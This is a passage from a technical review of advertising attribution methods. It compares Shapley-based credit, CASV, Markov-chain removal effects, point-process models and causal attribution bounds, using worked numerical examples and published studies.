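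Good predictions for real users do not guarantee good predictions for journeys in which some ad counts have been replaced with zeros. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested this kind of problem on artificial data for which they knew the correct explanation. Their model perfectly identified unusual records, each with 20 measurements. They then calculated Shapley values in a common way, by filling in missing measurements with values from other records. The explanations were wrong about a quarter of the time when the data had little noise and two thirds of the time when they had more. Replacing ad counts with zeros is a milder change, because a journey with fewer ads can be ordinary, but the risk is of the same kind. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) likewise warns that a model can be correct on its own data and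 still have drastically wrong Shapley values if it is wrong elsewhere.

Frye and colleagues propose filling in missing inputs with values that are realistic given the remaining inputs. In advertising, this could be worse than the problem it fixes. They show that, with a perfect model, the worth of a set of inputs becomes the purchase rate among people who share those inputs. People who saw no search ad mostly weren't shopping, so a useless search ad would get credit because the people who saw it were more likely to be shopping.

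Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that dropping an input should mean intervening on it, not conditioning on the remaining inputs. JD.com's masking takes this approach, which is the one an advertiser needs because it estimates what the same user would do without the ads. However, the estimate relies on predictions for journeys that are scarce in the data. Withholding ads at random would produce more of these journeys.

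Masking also leaves later ads in place. If the day-2 banner led the user to open the app again on day 3, not showing it would have prevented some of the day-3 views, but the masked journey still contains them.

### Ads that appear after a purchase

The network processes the days in both directions, so its prediction for day t also uses the ads that the user saw after day t. Du and colleagues include later ads because someone who buys a phone on Tuesday is less likely to search for one on Wednesday and so sees fewer search ads. Wednesday's ads therefore help predict whether the person bought on Tuesday. Of the three models tested, the two-way network ranked users best.

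They argue that this does not distort the credits, because the Shapley calculation covers only purchases on the last day, T, and compares different histories of ads up to that day. The prediction therefore uses no later ads.

The defence applies to the final calculation but not to the training. The network learns one set of weights from all 15 days, and on most of those days it can explain a purchase partly by what happened afterwards. This may change how much of the purchase it attributes to earlier ads. The advantage over a one-way network may also be smaller on day T, the only day that counts for credit, because there are no later ads to use.

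### Who saw the ads

Phone buyers saw an average of 147 Apple ads in 15 days, while people who bought no phone saw 17. Du and colleagues acknowledge that targeting may explain some of this gap, and that the lack of random variation in exposure limits their method.

They reply that randomising every type of ad would be too costly and complex at JD.com's scale. Instead, they give the network many user characteristics, hoping these account for most of the reasons why some people see more ads and buy more. They expect this to reduce the bias greatly, though not completely. The production version also includes an estimate of each user's existing tendency to buy the brand.

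The user characteristics were recorded at the start of the period, but a user can start wanting to buy partway through it. Someone who breaks their phone on day 10 might search for a new one, see dozens of ads and buy by day 15. Nothing recorded on day 1 distinguishes this person from a similar user whose phone still works.

The evidence for the reply is thin. Du and colleagues compared two simple linear models of a search ad, one of which gave each user a separate baseline tendency to buy. Earlier experiments at JD.com had found that this ad position raises sales, so they counted an estimate as reasonable if it was positive. The model with separate baselines produced fewer negative estimates. But as they explain, confounding in search mostly makes ads look too effective, and a test that only penalises negative estimates cannot detect overestimates.

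### Sequence and credit in later systems

LinkedIn's system accounts for the order of steps but doesn't use the Shapley value. *LiDDA* (Bencina, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that predicts conversions from a journey of emails, ads and clicks. The network also takes into account the number of days between each step and the end of the journey, and the day of the week. It uses attention, a mechanism that gives every element of a sequence a weight. LinkedIn scales these weights to add up to 1 and uses them as the credit.

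They chose attention partly because simulating journeys without some of their steps takes a lot of computation, and partly because it is hard to specify what such a journey would look like. When they tried another model's published code, its Shapley calculation could not run on journeys as long as LinkedIn's. They also compared attention with the change in predicted conversion as each step is added, and called the differences negligible, although one channel's share fell from 3.8 to 1.5 per cent.

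Attention weights alone don't show what would have happened without a given channel. They add up to 1 even if the customer would have converted anyway, so Bencina and colleagues adjust each channel's total with a separate model of overall conversions. When they shuffled the weights at random, a standard measure of predictive accuracy fell only from 0.956 to 0.928, which suggests that the predictions depend rather weakly on the weights used to assign credit. In three experiments that withheld emails, the measured shares were 9.7, 14.1 and 12.5 per cent, and the model's were 7.7, 15.0 and 15.2. The agreement is encouraging, but the margins of error were wide, and the third experiment was consistent with any share from 2 to 28 per cent.

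Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, uses leave-one-out effects. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ALM-MTA*, delete one video view from a user's history, keep the rest, and credit that video with the resulting fall in the predicted chance that the user will upload a video. They reject the assumption behind JD.com's reply, that recorded user features can remove confounding, because a platform's recommendation strategy and other hidden causes affect both what people watch and what they do.

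Liu and colleagues instead use the "front-door" method, which estimates how watching affects an intermediate step and how that step affects uploads, then combines the two estimates. It works only if the whole effect passes through the intermediate step and no hidden cause distorts either link. They measure the intermediate step partly by how similar the new upload is to the videos the user watched. This measure is unreliable, because someone who loves dancing may watch and post dance videos without one causing the other.

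Before credit can be divided, someone has to decide which steps count as players. JD.com's game includes only the purchased brand's own ads. Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba examined the question of which steps to include in *Can Large Language Models Identify Meaningful Touchpoints in Conversion Attribution?* (2026). They had people label 69,680 steps before 1,000 purchases on a large shopping site. About 19 per cent had an obvious link to the purchase, such as the same shop or brand. Another 15 per cent had a less direct link, such as that between a camera and a memory card. The researchers then tested how well eight language models identified these links, using a score out of 1 that falls with both missed links and false alarms. The best score was 0.91 for the obvious links but only 0.54 for the less direct ones, from a different model. The labels record whether a step is relevant to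 the purchase, not whether it influenced the buyer.

TikTok keeps its existing attribution and corrects it with experiments. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) places the combination of recurrent networks and Shapley values among methods that improve the division of credit along a journey but still rely on observational data. In eight comparisons with experiments, TikTok's uncorrected counts of attributed new users were too high by 179 to 334 per cent. TikTok's attribution is not a Shapley system, so these figures do not measure the error in JD.com's credits.

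Li and colleagues train a model on past experiments to estimate each day how many attributed users would have joined anyway, and they adjust the experiments for sign-ups that ads only brought forward. In the same eight comparisons, the corrected figures were between 7 per cent too low and 10 per cent too high. Li and colleagues then spread each correction over individual campaigns using scores that they do not interpret as causal effects, so the experiments support the channel totals but not the credit of any one campaign. Lewis and colleagues describe Amazon's system, which also combines randomised trials with machine learning to decide how much credit each ad receives.

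## The counterfactual adjusted Shapley value and customers who would have bought anyway

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Making Sense of Attribution in Online Advertising*, Antoine Désir describes a customer who already wants a product and buys it after clicking a paid search ad, but would have bought it through the unpaid link anyway. Common attribution rules credit the click for this purchase, even though the firm could have made the sale without paying for the click.

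In *Shapley Meets Uniform* (conference version 2019, journal version 2022), Désir, Raghav Singal, Omar Besbes, Vineet Goyal and Garud Iyengar propose a remedy called the counterfactual adjusted Shapley value, or CASV. It builds a subtraction into every comparison in the Shapley formula, whereas JD.com subtracts a single baseline, the predicted chance of buying with none of the brand's ads.

### Journeys as moves between states

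Singal and colleagues treat a journey as a series of moves between states, such as being unaware of a product, aware of it, interested in it or keen to have it. In each state the advertiser takes an action, such as sending an email, showing a display ad or doing nothing. The customer then stays in the same state, moves to another, buys, or leaves for good. The chance of each outcome depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the customer got there, so the model is a Markov chain.

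Doing nothing counts as an action, called "no-ad", and has its own outcomes because people also hear about products from friends, unpaid links and offline advertising. The method assigns credit to each pair of customer state and action, since the same email might have a large effect on someone new to the product but none on someone about to buy.

Suppose a shop shows a video to every new visitor and a search ad to everyone who becomes interested. The chances below are invented.

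| State and action | Becomes interested | Buys | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, video | 60% | – | 40% |
| New, no ad | 20% | – | 80% |
| Interested, search ad | – | 50% | 50% |
| Interested, no ad | – | 40% | 60% |

With both ads running, 60 of 100 new visitors become interested and 30 buy. With only the video, 24 would buy, because most interested people would still find the unpaid link. With only the search ad, 10 would buy, and with neither ad, 8 would. Together, the ads cause 22 purchases. Switching off only the video would lose 20 purchases, and switching off only the search ad would lose 6. These are total effects, because the model lets the rest of the journey change when an ad is removed.

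### What the ordinary Shapley value misses

The Shapley value needs a worth for every set of pairs, so the analyst must decide what happens when a customer reaches a state whose pair is missing from the set. Singal and colleagues use an artificial "zero-value action", which always ends the journey without a purchase. In the shop, the video alone is then worth nothing, because everyone it interests leaves at the next state. The search ad alone is also worth nothing, and the two ads together are worth 30, so each gets 15.

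That is far too much for a search ad that adds only 6 purchases. Singal and colleagues give a more extreme example, with a single state in which every customer buys whether or not they see the ad. With this worth function, the ordinary Shapley value credits the ad with every purchase, because the formula compares showing the ad with the customer leaving, not with what the customer would do without the ad.

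CASV changes the comparison. For each pair i there is a stand-in, $i_0$, which covers the same customers in the same state but has the outcomes of the no-ad action. The credit is

$$\psi_i = \sum_{X \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|X|!\,(n-|X|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(X \cup \{i\}) - v(X \cup \{i_0\})\bigr)$$

where N is the set of all n pairs. The weights are Shapley's. The only change is that the second term contains the stand-in, where the ordinary formula has nothing. In the single-state case both terms are the same and the ad gets zero.

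In the shop, the video's credit is the average of two differences. If the search ad is missing, nobody buys with either the video or its stand-in, so the difference is 0. If the search ad is present, 30 customers buy with the video and 10 with the stand-in, so the difference is 20. The video's credit is therefore 10. The search ad's credit is half of 30 − 24, which is 3.

A simpler fix would be to treat a missing ad as "no ad" from the start, so that the empty set is worth 8, the video alone 24, the search ad alone 10 and both together 30. The ordinary Shapley value then gives the video (16 + 20) / 2 = 18 and the search ad (2 + 6) / 2 = 4. These add up to the 22 purchases that the ads caused, and an ad that changes nothing gets zero. Singal and colleagues considered this worth function but rejected it because the ads could "free ride" on the value of the no-ad action. For instance, the video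 would get credit for people who became interested because of it and then bought through the unpaid link, and the link would get none.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the credit is for. The shop pays nothing for the link, and the purchases that the video leads to through it would not happen without the video, so a shop deciding whether to keep the video should count all of them.

### Four properties and a misleading remainder

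Singal and colleagues justify CASV by adapting Shapley's axioms, and they prove that CASV is the only rule that satisfies all four new versions. The proof does not need the Markov assumption. Two of the properties carry over easily. Linearity is essentially Shapley's additivity. The counterfactual null player property gives zero to a pair that, in any set, does no better than its stand-in, so the useless search ad gets no credit.

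Counterfactual symmetry gives two pairs equal credit under two conditions. For every set that contains neither pair, each must add as much over its stand-in as the other does. When both are present, replacing either one with its stand-in must have the same effect.

Counterfactual efficiency requires the credits to add up to the total value minus a counterfactual value. This difference is generally not the same as incremental revenue. To find the counterfactual value, the analyst replaces one pair with its stand-in, calculates that pair's ordinary Shapley value in the altered model, repeats this separately for every other pair, and adds the results. In the shop, replacing the video leaves 10 purchases, of which its stand-in gets half, or 5. Replacing the search ad leaves 24, of which its stand-in gets 12. The counterfactual value is therefore 17, and the two ads share the other 13 purchases.

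Without any ads, 8 people would buy, and no campaign the shop could run would produce exactly 17 purchases. Singal and colleagues suggest assigning the 17 purchases to the no-ad action afterwards. An advertiser who mistook those 17 for the baseline would conclude that the ads cause 13 purchases, when they cause 22.

The gap between the counterfactual value and the true baseline doesn't appear in the paper's illustrations. In all but one, a customer who sees no ad leaves at once, so both values are zero. The exception is the single-state case, where the two also agree because there is only one ad to replace.

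### Equal shares with a correction

The formula appears to require as much computation as the Shapley value, but Singal and colleagues prove that for a Markov chain it reduces to a rule that divides credit for each purchase among the steps in the customer's journey.

1. A missing pair ends the journey. A purchase therefore counts towards the worth of a set only if the set contains every pair on that customer's path.
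2. As in GroupM's formula, the ordinary Shapley value then divides the purchase equally, here among the distinct pairs on the path. This is the "unique-uniform" rule with pairs in place of channels.
3. CASV subtracts from each pair's credit what its stand-in would have earned under the same rule.

"Unique" means that a pair counts once, no matter how often it occurs on the path. Suppose someone receives four emails while unaware, then sees one display ad while aware and buys. Counting every step would give the emails four fifths of the credit, but counting only unique pairs gives them half. An email sent while the customer is unaware and one sent once they are aware are different pairs, so each gets a share.

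The correction can also be applied path by path. On a path with u distinct pairs that ends in a purchase, the credit of action a in state s is

$$\frac{1}{u}\left(1 - \prod_{s'} \left(\frac{p^{0}_{ss'}}{p^{a}_{ss'}}\right)^{n_{ss'}}\right)$$

where $p^{a}_{ss'}$ is the chance of moving from s to s′ after the action, $p^{0}_{ss'}$ is the same chance with no ad, and $n_{ss'}$ counts how often that move followed the action on this path. In the shop, every buyer's path has two pairs. The video made interest three times as likely, 60 per cent against 20, so it keeps ½ × (1 − 1/3) = 1/3 of each purchase, or 10 in all. The search ad keeps ½ × (1 − 0.4/0.5) = 1/10, or 3 in all.

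The numbers for single paths make sense only as parts of an average. Suppose each email has a 90 per cent chance of leaving a customer in the same state and a 10 per cent chance of moving them on, compared with 95 and 5 per cent with no ad. If thirteen emails fail and the fourteenth succeeds, the product is slightly above 1, so the emails get negative credit for that purchase, because a journey this slow is slightly more likely without emails.

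Equal division causes another problem, which the correction doesn't remove. Suppose the shop adds a banner before the video, and the banner doesn't affect whether visitors go on to the video. The banner rightly gets zero. But every path now contains three pairs instead of two, so the video's credit falls from 10 to 6.7 and the search ad's from 3 to 2, although both work as well as before. The unassigned remainder rises from 17 to more than 21. With the worth function that Singal and colleagues rejected, the video and search ad would keep their credits of 18 and 4.

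Singal and colleagues acknowledge that the unique-uniform rule gives a channel a reason to pose as two smaller ones. Under the ordinary value, a video seller that appeared as two separate ads on every path would raise its credit from 15 to 20.

### Deleting a channel from the chain

Nieuwkerk writes in a thesis that Archak, Mirrokni and Muthukrishnan were the first to use Markov chains to model customers for attribution, in 2010, and that they proposed six measures of credit, including the removal effect. *Mapping the customer journey* (Anderl, Becker and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to higher-order chains, in which the next move depends on several previous steps, not only the last.

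The states in these models are the channels, plus a start, a purchase and an exit. The analyst uses the records to estimate how often customers move from one state to another. To find a channel's removal effect, the analyst deletes the channel, sends everyone who would have reached it to the exit, and measures how much the chance of a purchase falls.

In the shop, all 30 buyers pass through both the video and the search ad. Deleting either one loses all 30 purchases, so each has a removal effect of 30. Analysts usually scale removal effects to add up to the total, which gives each channel 15. The ordinary Shapley value gives the same result when a missing pair ends the journey, and for the same reason. Deleting a channel in this way removes its customers along with its ads, including customers who would have taken the unpaid link. The removal effect is therefore the number of purchases in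 the model whose journeys include the channel, whether or not the channel influenced them. Giving the model a longer memory improves its description of journeys but does not change what deletion assumes.

Singal and colleagues examine a better version, which replaces the ad with the no-ad action and lets the journey continue. This gives the total effects of 20 and 6. They object that such effects can add up to much more than the value created.

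Scaling the effects down can also distort them. In another of their examples, half the customers buy straight after the first ad, and the rest buy only if they see every ad in the series. With nine ads in total, removing the first loses every purchase and removing any other loses half. After scaling, the first ad gets 20 per cent of the credit, and its share shrinks towards zero as the series grows, though half the buyers never saw another ad. CASV gives it 56 per cent.

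The table compares the measures for the shop, per 100 new visitors.

| Measure | Video | Search ad | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last touch | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Removal effect, deleted channel loses its customers | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| The same, scaled to the total | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total effect, ad replaced by no ad | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Shapley value, missing ad ends the journey | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| CASV | 10 | 3 | 13 |
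| Shapley value, missing ad means no ad | 18 | 4 | 22 |

Only the last row adds up to the purchases that the ads caused. CASV gives each ad half of its total effect here, because each path has two pairs. It ranks the ads correctly, but a shop that compared the video's credit of 10 with its cost might drop the video even though it brings in 20.

### Several million journeys for one software product

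Singal and colleagues tested the measures on records from a Fortune 500 company that sells software online. The data covered several million users, a few hundred thousand of whom bought the product. Each journey began when the user created an account on the company's website and lasted up to eight months. The researchers classed users as "unaware" before they received an ad, "aware" after they received one, "interested" after they opened an email, and in a state of "desire" after they clicked an ad. Since nobody records the absence of an ad, they inserted a no-ad action whenever ten days passed without contact.

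They estimated the chances of each move by counting, then simulated 100,000 journeys from the fitted model. Each measure took less than a second to calculate. The table gives each action's percentage of the credit, added up over the four states.

| Measure | No ad | Email | Display ad | Search-ad click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last touch | 10 | 41 | 12 | 37 |
| Effect of replacing with no ad, scaled | 0 | 86 | 7 | 7 |
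| Equal shares for every step | 11 | 77 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value (unique-uniform) | 26 | 36 | 20 | 17 |
| CASV | 50 | 29 | 7 | 14 |

Emails made up most of the recorded actions, so rules that count every email favour them heavily. Counting each pair once cuts the emails' share by more than half. The correction then moves about a quarter of all credit from the ads to "no ad", and display ads lose the most. Singal and colleagues had no experiment to compare these figures with, and present them as an illustration of how the measures differ.

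The 50 per cent for "no ad" depends on the ten-day rule. When the researchers inserted a no-ad action after seven days of silence instead, its share rose to 57 per cent and email's fell to 25. After fourteen days, "no ad" got 43 per cent and email 33. Singal and colleagues expected these shifts and regard the overall pattern as robust. But the number of people who would have bought anyway cannot depend on how long a silence the analyst counts as a no-ad action. A likely cause is the effect of the useless banner, since a silence that enters the path as an extra pair dilutes the credit of the ads around it.

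The result for the search ad is more awkward, because that ad was the motivating example. Its share falls only from 17 to 14 per cent. CASV gives little credit to search clicks by users in the state of desire. Singal and colleagues take this as support for the view that these users would have used the unpaid link. But considerable credit still goes to clicks by "unaware" users, some of whom probably knew the product already and searched for it to buy it. The company knew about a search ad only if the user clicked it. The model therefore compares people who searched and clicked with people who did nothing for ten days, but the relevant comparison is with people who searched and saw no ad.

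### When the states leave something out

The unique-uniform theorem requires the current state to contain everything about the past that affects the next move. The correction also requires that, within a state, people who get the ad and people who don't are otherwise alike.

Suppose half of the interested customers have already decided to buy and the other half never will. Only those in the first half search for the product and see the ad, so the ad has no effect. In the records, though, everyone who saw it bought and nobody else did. The chance of buying with no ad appears to be zero, so the correction removes nothing. Adding a "decided" state would solve this if the shop could tell which customers had decided, and if some of them saw no ad.

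The software data show signs of this problem. In every state but the first, users were more likely to buy at the next step if they received no ad than if they received an email. Singal and colleagues suspect that people inclined to buy may have received fewer ads, or that offline advertising influenced purchases. "Unaware" users were also more likely than "aware" ones to buy straight after an ad. This is less surprising given that all the "unaware" users had already opened an account with the company.

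The number of states affects credit too. Singal and colleagues prove that the ratio between an action's credit as a single player and the sum of its credits in each state can be arbitrarily large. In the software data, treating each action as a single player lowered the credit for "no ad" and for email by around 10 per cent. A firm that splits "aware" into several levels creates more state-action pairs for the same emails, which can change the emails' share of credit even if customers behave the same way.

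A state model also needs to follow one person for months. Users who clear their cookies, the small files that identify them to websites, drop out of the record. In *The journey towards discovering a novel marketing attribution method*, Filippou (2026) reports that privacy laws and Apple's tracking restrictions have made such records scarcer, and proposes estimating channels' influence without data on individual users.

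### Steps with times attached

Like the method of Kelly and colleagues, the chain records the order of steps but not the time between them. *A Graphical Point Process Framework for Understanding Removal Effects in Multi-Touch Attribution* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism of *Shapley Meets Uniform*. Singal and colleagues allow for adding time to the definition of a state, but each added distinction means more pairs to estimate and more players to share the credit.

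Tao and colleagues, who worked at Pennsylvania State University and Adobe, model a journey as a series of events at exact times. Each type of event, such as a search ad appearing, a click or a purchase, has a rate at which it is likely to happen at any given moment. In the simplest example they describe, the Hawkes process, the rate for events of type e is

$$\lambda_e(t) = \mu_e + \sum_{i:\,t_i < t} h_{e_i e}(t - t_i)$$

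Here $\mu_e$ is a background rate, and the sum runs over the customer's earlier events. An event of type $e_i$ at time $t_i$ adds $h_{e_i e}(t - t_i)$ to the rate, which can shrink as time passes. Events can raise the rates of other ads and clicks as well as purchases.

Tao and colleagues derive two removal effects from this model. The direct effect is an event's leave-one-out effect, expressed as a share of the purchase rate. The total effect also accounts for the loss of later customer actions that the event may have prompted.

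Suppose that the purchase rate at the moment of purchase is 0.10 per day, of which the background contributes 0.01, a video 0.02 and a later search click 0.07. The direct effects are 20 per cent for the video and 70 per cent for the click, and the background accounts for the other 10. Suppose also that the video accounted for three quarters of the rate of search clicks when the click happened. There is then a three-in-four chance that the click would not have occurred without the video. The expected purchase rate without the video would be 0.01 + ¼ × 0.07 = 0.0275, which is 72.5 per cent lower than 0.10, so the video's total effect is 72.5 per cent.

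The direct effects and the background add up to the whole because the rates add, and a Shapley value calculated from the same rates would give the same figures. The total effects, 72.5 and 70 per cent, overlap, so they can't be used as shares.

Tao and colleagues tested the method on journeys simulated with a Hawkes process and with a modified version of Google's DASS simulator. The method measured the channels' contributions better than commonly used models. Because it is built on a Hawkes process itself, the Hawkes test suits it, and the Google simulator is the more independent check.

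The links between types of event come from Granger causality, which tests whether past events of one type help predict events of another. Prediction does not establish cause. For example, a search click by someone who has already chosen the product predicts the purchase very well but may not have caused it.

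## Two ads in sequence, where the first affects whether the second is seen

When one step leads to another, their total effects overlap, as they did in the model of Tao and colleagues, so they can't be used as shares of the revenue. In *Causal Attribution Bounds*, Weitze (2025) studies the smallest case of this problem, in which two ads reach the same person one after the other. Weitze argues that no single division of the revenue is correct, even when every counterfactual is known, and recommends reporting the range of defensible divisions.

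So far, the shop could withdraw A and still show B. Suppose instead that all 100 users see A, and that only people who have seen A ever see B. A might be a video that leads people to search for the shoe, and B the ad above the search results. Revenue is the same as in the case where the ads help each other: 10 with neither ad, 20 with A only, 30 with B only and 60 with both. The 30 is now what the shop would earn if it could show B to people who had never seen A. Removing A also removes B, so revenue falls from 60 to 10 and the shop loses all 50 of its incremental revenue.

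### Five parts of a combined effect

Weitze calls the revenue above the baseline the combined effect and splits it into five parts.

- A's direct effect is what A adds when B is absent.
- B's direct effect is what B adds when A is absent, counted only for people who would see B anyway. (Tao and colleagues use "direct effect" for something else, the loss from removing a step while the others stay.)
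- The indirect effect is what B adds by itself for people who see B only because of A.
- The direct interaction is the extra revenue that the ads produce only together, among people who would see B anyway.
- The indirect interaction is the same extra revenue among people whom A led to B.

In the shop, A alone adds 10, B alone adds 20, and the pair adds another 20. The table applies these figures to three versions of the shop, assuming that the ads work equally well on everyone. The last two rows give the ranges that Weitze's method allows.

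| Part | Everyone sees B anyway | Half see B anyway, half only after A | Everyone sees B only after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's direct effect | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B's direct effect | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Indirect effect | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Direct interaction | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Indirect interaction | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| **Combined effect** | **50** | **50** | **50** |
| Range of credit for A | 10 to 30 | 10 to 40 | 10 to 50 |
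| Range of credit for B | 20 to 40 | 10 to 40 | 0 to 40 |

The sales records would look the same in all three versions, since 100 users saw both ads and 60 bought.

### Holding B fixed or letting it respond

One way to divide the 50 is to switch the ads off one at a time and credit each with the resulting fall in revenue. The split depends on the order, and also on what happens to B when A is switched off.

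If the analyst holds B fixed, so that people still see it without A, A gets 30 when the analyst removes it first and 10 when the analyst removes B first. The Shapley values are again 20 for A and 30 for B.

Now suppose the analyst lets B respond, so that B disappears along with A.

1. Switching off A first lowers revenue from 60 to 10. A gets 50 and nothing is left for B.
2. Switching off B first still gives B 40 and A 10, because a later ad cannot affect who saw an earlier one.

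The average is now 30 for A and 20 for B.

Both results are proper Shapley values, and they differ only in the worth of B by itself. If including B in a coalition means that people see B, that worth is 30. If it means that people can see B only if they get that far, nobody sees B without A, and the worth is 10. The two versions agree whenever A has no effect on who sees B.

For a shop asking what would happen without A, the relevant comparison lets B go unseen when A is removed, because the shop never produces a journey with B and no A. That comparison gives 50, but the Shapley value is 30 because it averages the 50 with the 10 that A would add if the shop had already withdrawn B.

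### Four properties that many divisions share

Weitze calls a division causal if it gives each ad its own direct effect and some share of each joint effect:

$$\psi_A = D_A + \lambda_1 I + \lambda_2 X_D + \lambda_3 X_I$$

$$\psi_B = D_B + (1-\lambda_1) I + (1-\lambda_2) X_D + (1-\lambda_3) X_I$$

Here $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the direct effects, $I$ is the indirect effect, and $X_D$ and $X_I$ are the direct and indirect interactions. Each λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets A's share of one joint effect. The argument for leaving the λs open is that both ads can fairly be credited, since nobody would have reached B without A, and getting there would have been worth nothing without B.

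Weitze also derives this formula from four properties and proves that a division satisfies all four if and only if it follows the formula.

- Linearity is Shapley's additivity with one addition, that a change from dollars to cents multiplies every credit by 100.
- No Credit for No Effect gives zero to an ad that cannot appear or that changes nothing. For A, that includes changing nothing through B.
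- No Blame for No Harm rules out negative credit for an ad that always helps, provided that its help does not shrink when the other ad is present.
- Symmetry of Causal Changes covers people whom A steers away from B. The credit for leading someone to B must equal the credit lost by keeping away someone who would otherwise have seen it.

Last-touch attribution violates No Credit for No Effect. If A alone raised revenue from 10 to 60 and B did nothing, last touch would still credit B with the full increase of 50. It also falls outside the formula when the ads help each other, because it again gives B 50, including the 10 that is A's direct effect.

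Both versions of the Shapley value fit the formula. Holding B fixed gives B the whole indirect effect and splits the interactions equally between the ads, so the λs are 0, ½ and ½. Letting B respond splits all three joint effects equally, so each λ is ½. Other rules also qualify, because Weitze's list leaves out Shapley's symmetry axiom, which requires an equal split between steps that add the same amount. Leaving it out seems reasonable here, since only the first ad can bring people to the second.

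### Ranges of credit

Weitze proposes reporting the smallest and largest credit that any causal division allows, and calls these the attribution bounds. In the shop where B follows A, they are 10 to 50 for A and 0 to 40 for B. Even a perfect record of every counterfactual would not narrow them, because they reflect uncertainty about what "contribution" should mean.

The low end of each ad's range is what the ad brings in if the shop never runs the other one (10 for A, 0 for B), and the high end is what the shop would lose by dropping the ad (50 for A, 40 for B). The Shapley value that lets B respond is always halfway between the two ends, because it sets every λ to ½.

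When the ads can replace each other, the range of permitted credit can extend beyond the total being divided. If either ad alone brings in 60, and B again reaches only people who saw A, then A's direct effect is 50, the indirect effect is 50 and the indirect interaction is −50. One permitted division gives A the whole indirect effect and B the whole negative interaction, so A gets 100 and B gets −50. Another gives A nothing and B 50. A's credit can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100, though there is only 50 to divide, and B's can be negative even though B never lost the shop a sale. No Blame for No Harm doesn't prevent this, because B adds less when A is present.

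### Why the experiment has to be about eligibility

Weitze proves that no experiment can measure the bounds without a further assumption. The proof uses two populations that look identical in every experiment. In round numbers, suppose that 50 of 100 people would go on to see B if they saw A, that 50 of the 100 would buy if they saw B without A, and that nobody buys in any other circumstances. The two groups of 50 share 25 people in one population and 45 in the other, so A's range is −25 to 25 purchases in the first and −45 to 45 in the second. The shop can't measure this overlap, because it would have to show a person A to learn whether A leads them to B, and withhold A from the same person to learn whether they would buy after B alone.

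The problem goes away if the three joint effects, averaged over all users, have the same sign (or are zero). The unobservable quantities then drop out of the calculation, and the shop needs only four randomly chosen groups, which may see neither ad, only A, only B, or both. Within each group, people see an ad only if their own behaviour leads them to it. Kelly and colleagues describe an experiment that creates these groups by switching channels on and off. In the shop where B follows A, the groups spend 10, 20, 10 and 60. The bounds for A are 20 − 10 = 10 and 60 − 10 = 50, and those for B are 10 − 10 = 0 and 60 − 20 = 40.

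Randomising who actually sees each ad would not measure the indirect effect, because it would override the searching that takes people from A to B and produces that effect. The group that saw only B would still spend 30, which is enough to calculate the Shapley value that holds B fixed. Weitze also shows that an experiment on eligibility estimates the four averages at least as precisely as the alternatives, because it assigns no users to forced exposures.

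The assumption about signs fails when A leads people to B and the two ads are substitutes. If either ad suffices, the four groups spend 10, 60, 10 and 60, so the calculation returns exactly 50 for A and 0 for B. The true range for A under Weitze's definition is 0 to 100. An analyst who assumed matching signs would therefore report complete agreement in a case where the possible disagreement is greatest under the definition. The shop might still prefer these figures, though wrong under the definition, because B reaches nobody by itself and adds nothing after A. The wide range comes from the effect B would have if people saw it alone, which they never do.

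Without an experiment, Weitze assumes that each step is as good as random, given the recorded facts about the person and the earlier step. This assumption is least believable for search ads.

### A news story and a programme for toddlers

Weitze estimated the bounds for two published experiments, neither about advertising. In a 2008 study by Brader, Valentino and Suhay, people read a news story about either Latino or European immigrants. The first cause is the Latino version of the story, the second is the reader's anxiety, and the outcome is hostility to immigrants. The other study, by Gertler and colleagues in 2014, followed up growth-stunted toddlers in Jamaica who had received a nutritional supplement, psychosocial stimulation, both or neither. Weitze treats stimulation as the first cause, the supplement as the second, and the logarithm of later earnings as the outcome.

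| | News story and anxiety (standard deviations of hostility) | Stimulation and supplement (log earnings) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined effect | 0.451 | 0.119 |
| Direct effect of the first cause | 0.087 | 0.178 |
| Direct effect of the second cause | 0.345 | −0.053 |
| Indirect effect | 0.068 | −0.003 |
| Direct interaction | −0.025 | −0.003 |
| Indirect interaction | −0.024 | −0.000 |
| Range for the first cause | 0.037 to 0.156 | 0.172 to 0.178 |
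| Range for the second cause | 0.295 to 0.413 | −0.060 to −0.053 |

The credit for the news story varies fourfold depending on the rule. The lowest estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.017 to 0.106, and the highest is clearly positive. A researcher could therefore play down or stress the story's influence through the choice of rule. Even the Shapley value gives either about 0.06 or about 0.10, depending on whether anxiety is allowed to respond to the story. The credit for anxiety is positive and significant under every rule.

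That last finding depends on an assumption that may not hold. The experimenters randomly assigned the stories but not anxiety, and readers who already disliked immigrants may have been more anxious after reading. This would inflate the whole range for anxiety, and the bounds would not show it. The sample is also small (265 people), so each end of the story's range has a confidence interval at least as wide as the range itself.

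The Jamaican ranges are so narrow that the choice of rule hardly matters, mostly because of the experiment's design. The experimenters assigned the two treatments independently, so stimulation could not change who got the supplement, and the true indirect effect is zero. Only the direct interaction could have widened the ranges, and its estimate is also close to zero. Despite the narrow ranges, the estimates are imprecise. The researchers re-interviewed 105 of the original 129 participants, about 26 for each combination of treatments, and the combined effect is not statistically significant (p = 0.355).

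A shop could narrow its own ranges in the same way, by showing B at random to people whether or not they had seen A. But this would remove A's effect on whether people see B, which is part of what the shop wanted to credit.

### Shapley values that follow the causal order

Two groups of researchers had already changed the Shapley value to account for some causes coming before others. Both wanted to explain a machine-learning model's predictions and treated its inputs as the players.

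In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) drop the symmetry axiom and average only over joining orders that fit what the analyst knows about causes. If A always leads to B, the two carry the same information, and symmetry would split the credit equally even if the analyst wanted to give it all to A. Their "distal" weighting puts known causes before their effects, which favours root causes, and a "proximate" weighting does the reverse. Any weighting of the orders preserves Shapley's other three axioms. Game theorists call the results random-order values, a family that includes the observed-order weights Dalessandro and colleagues rejected in 2012.

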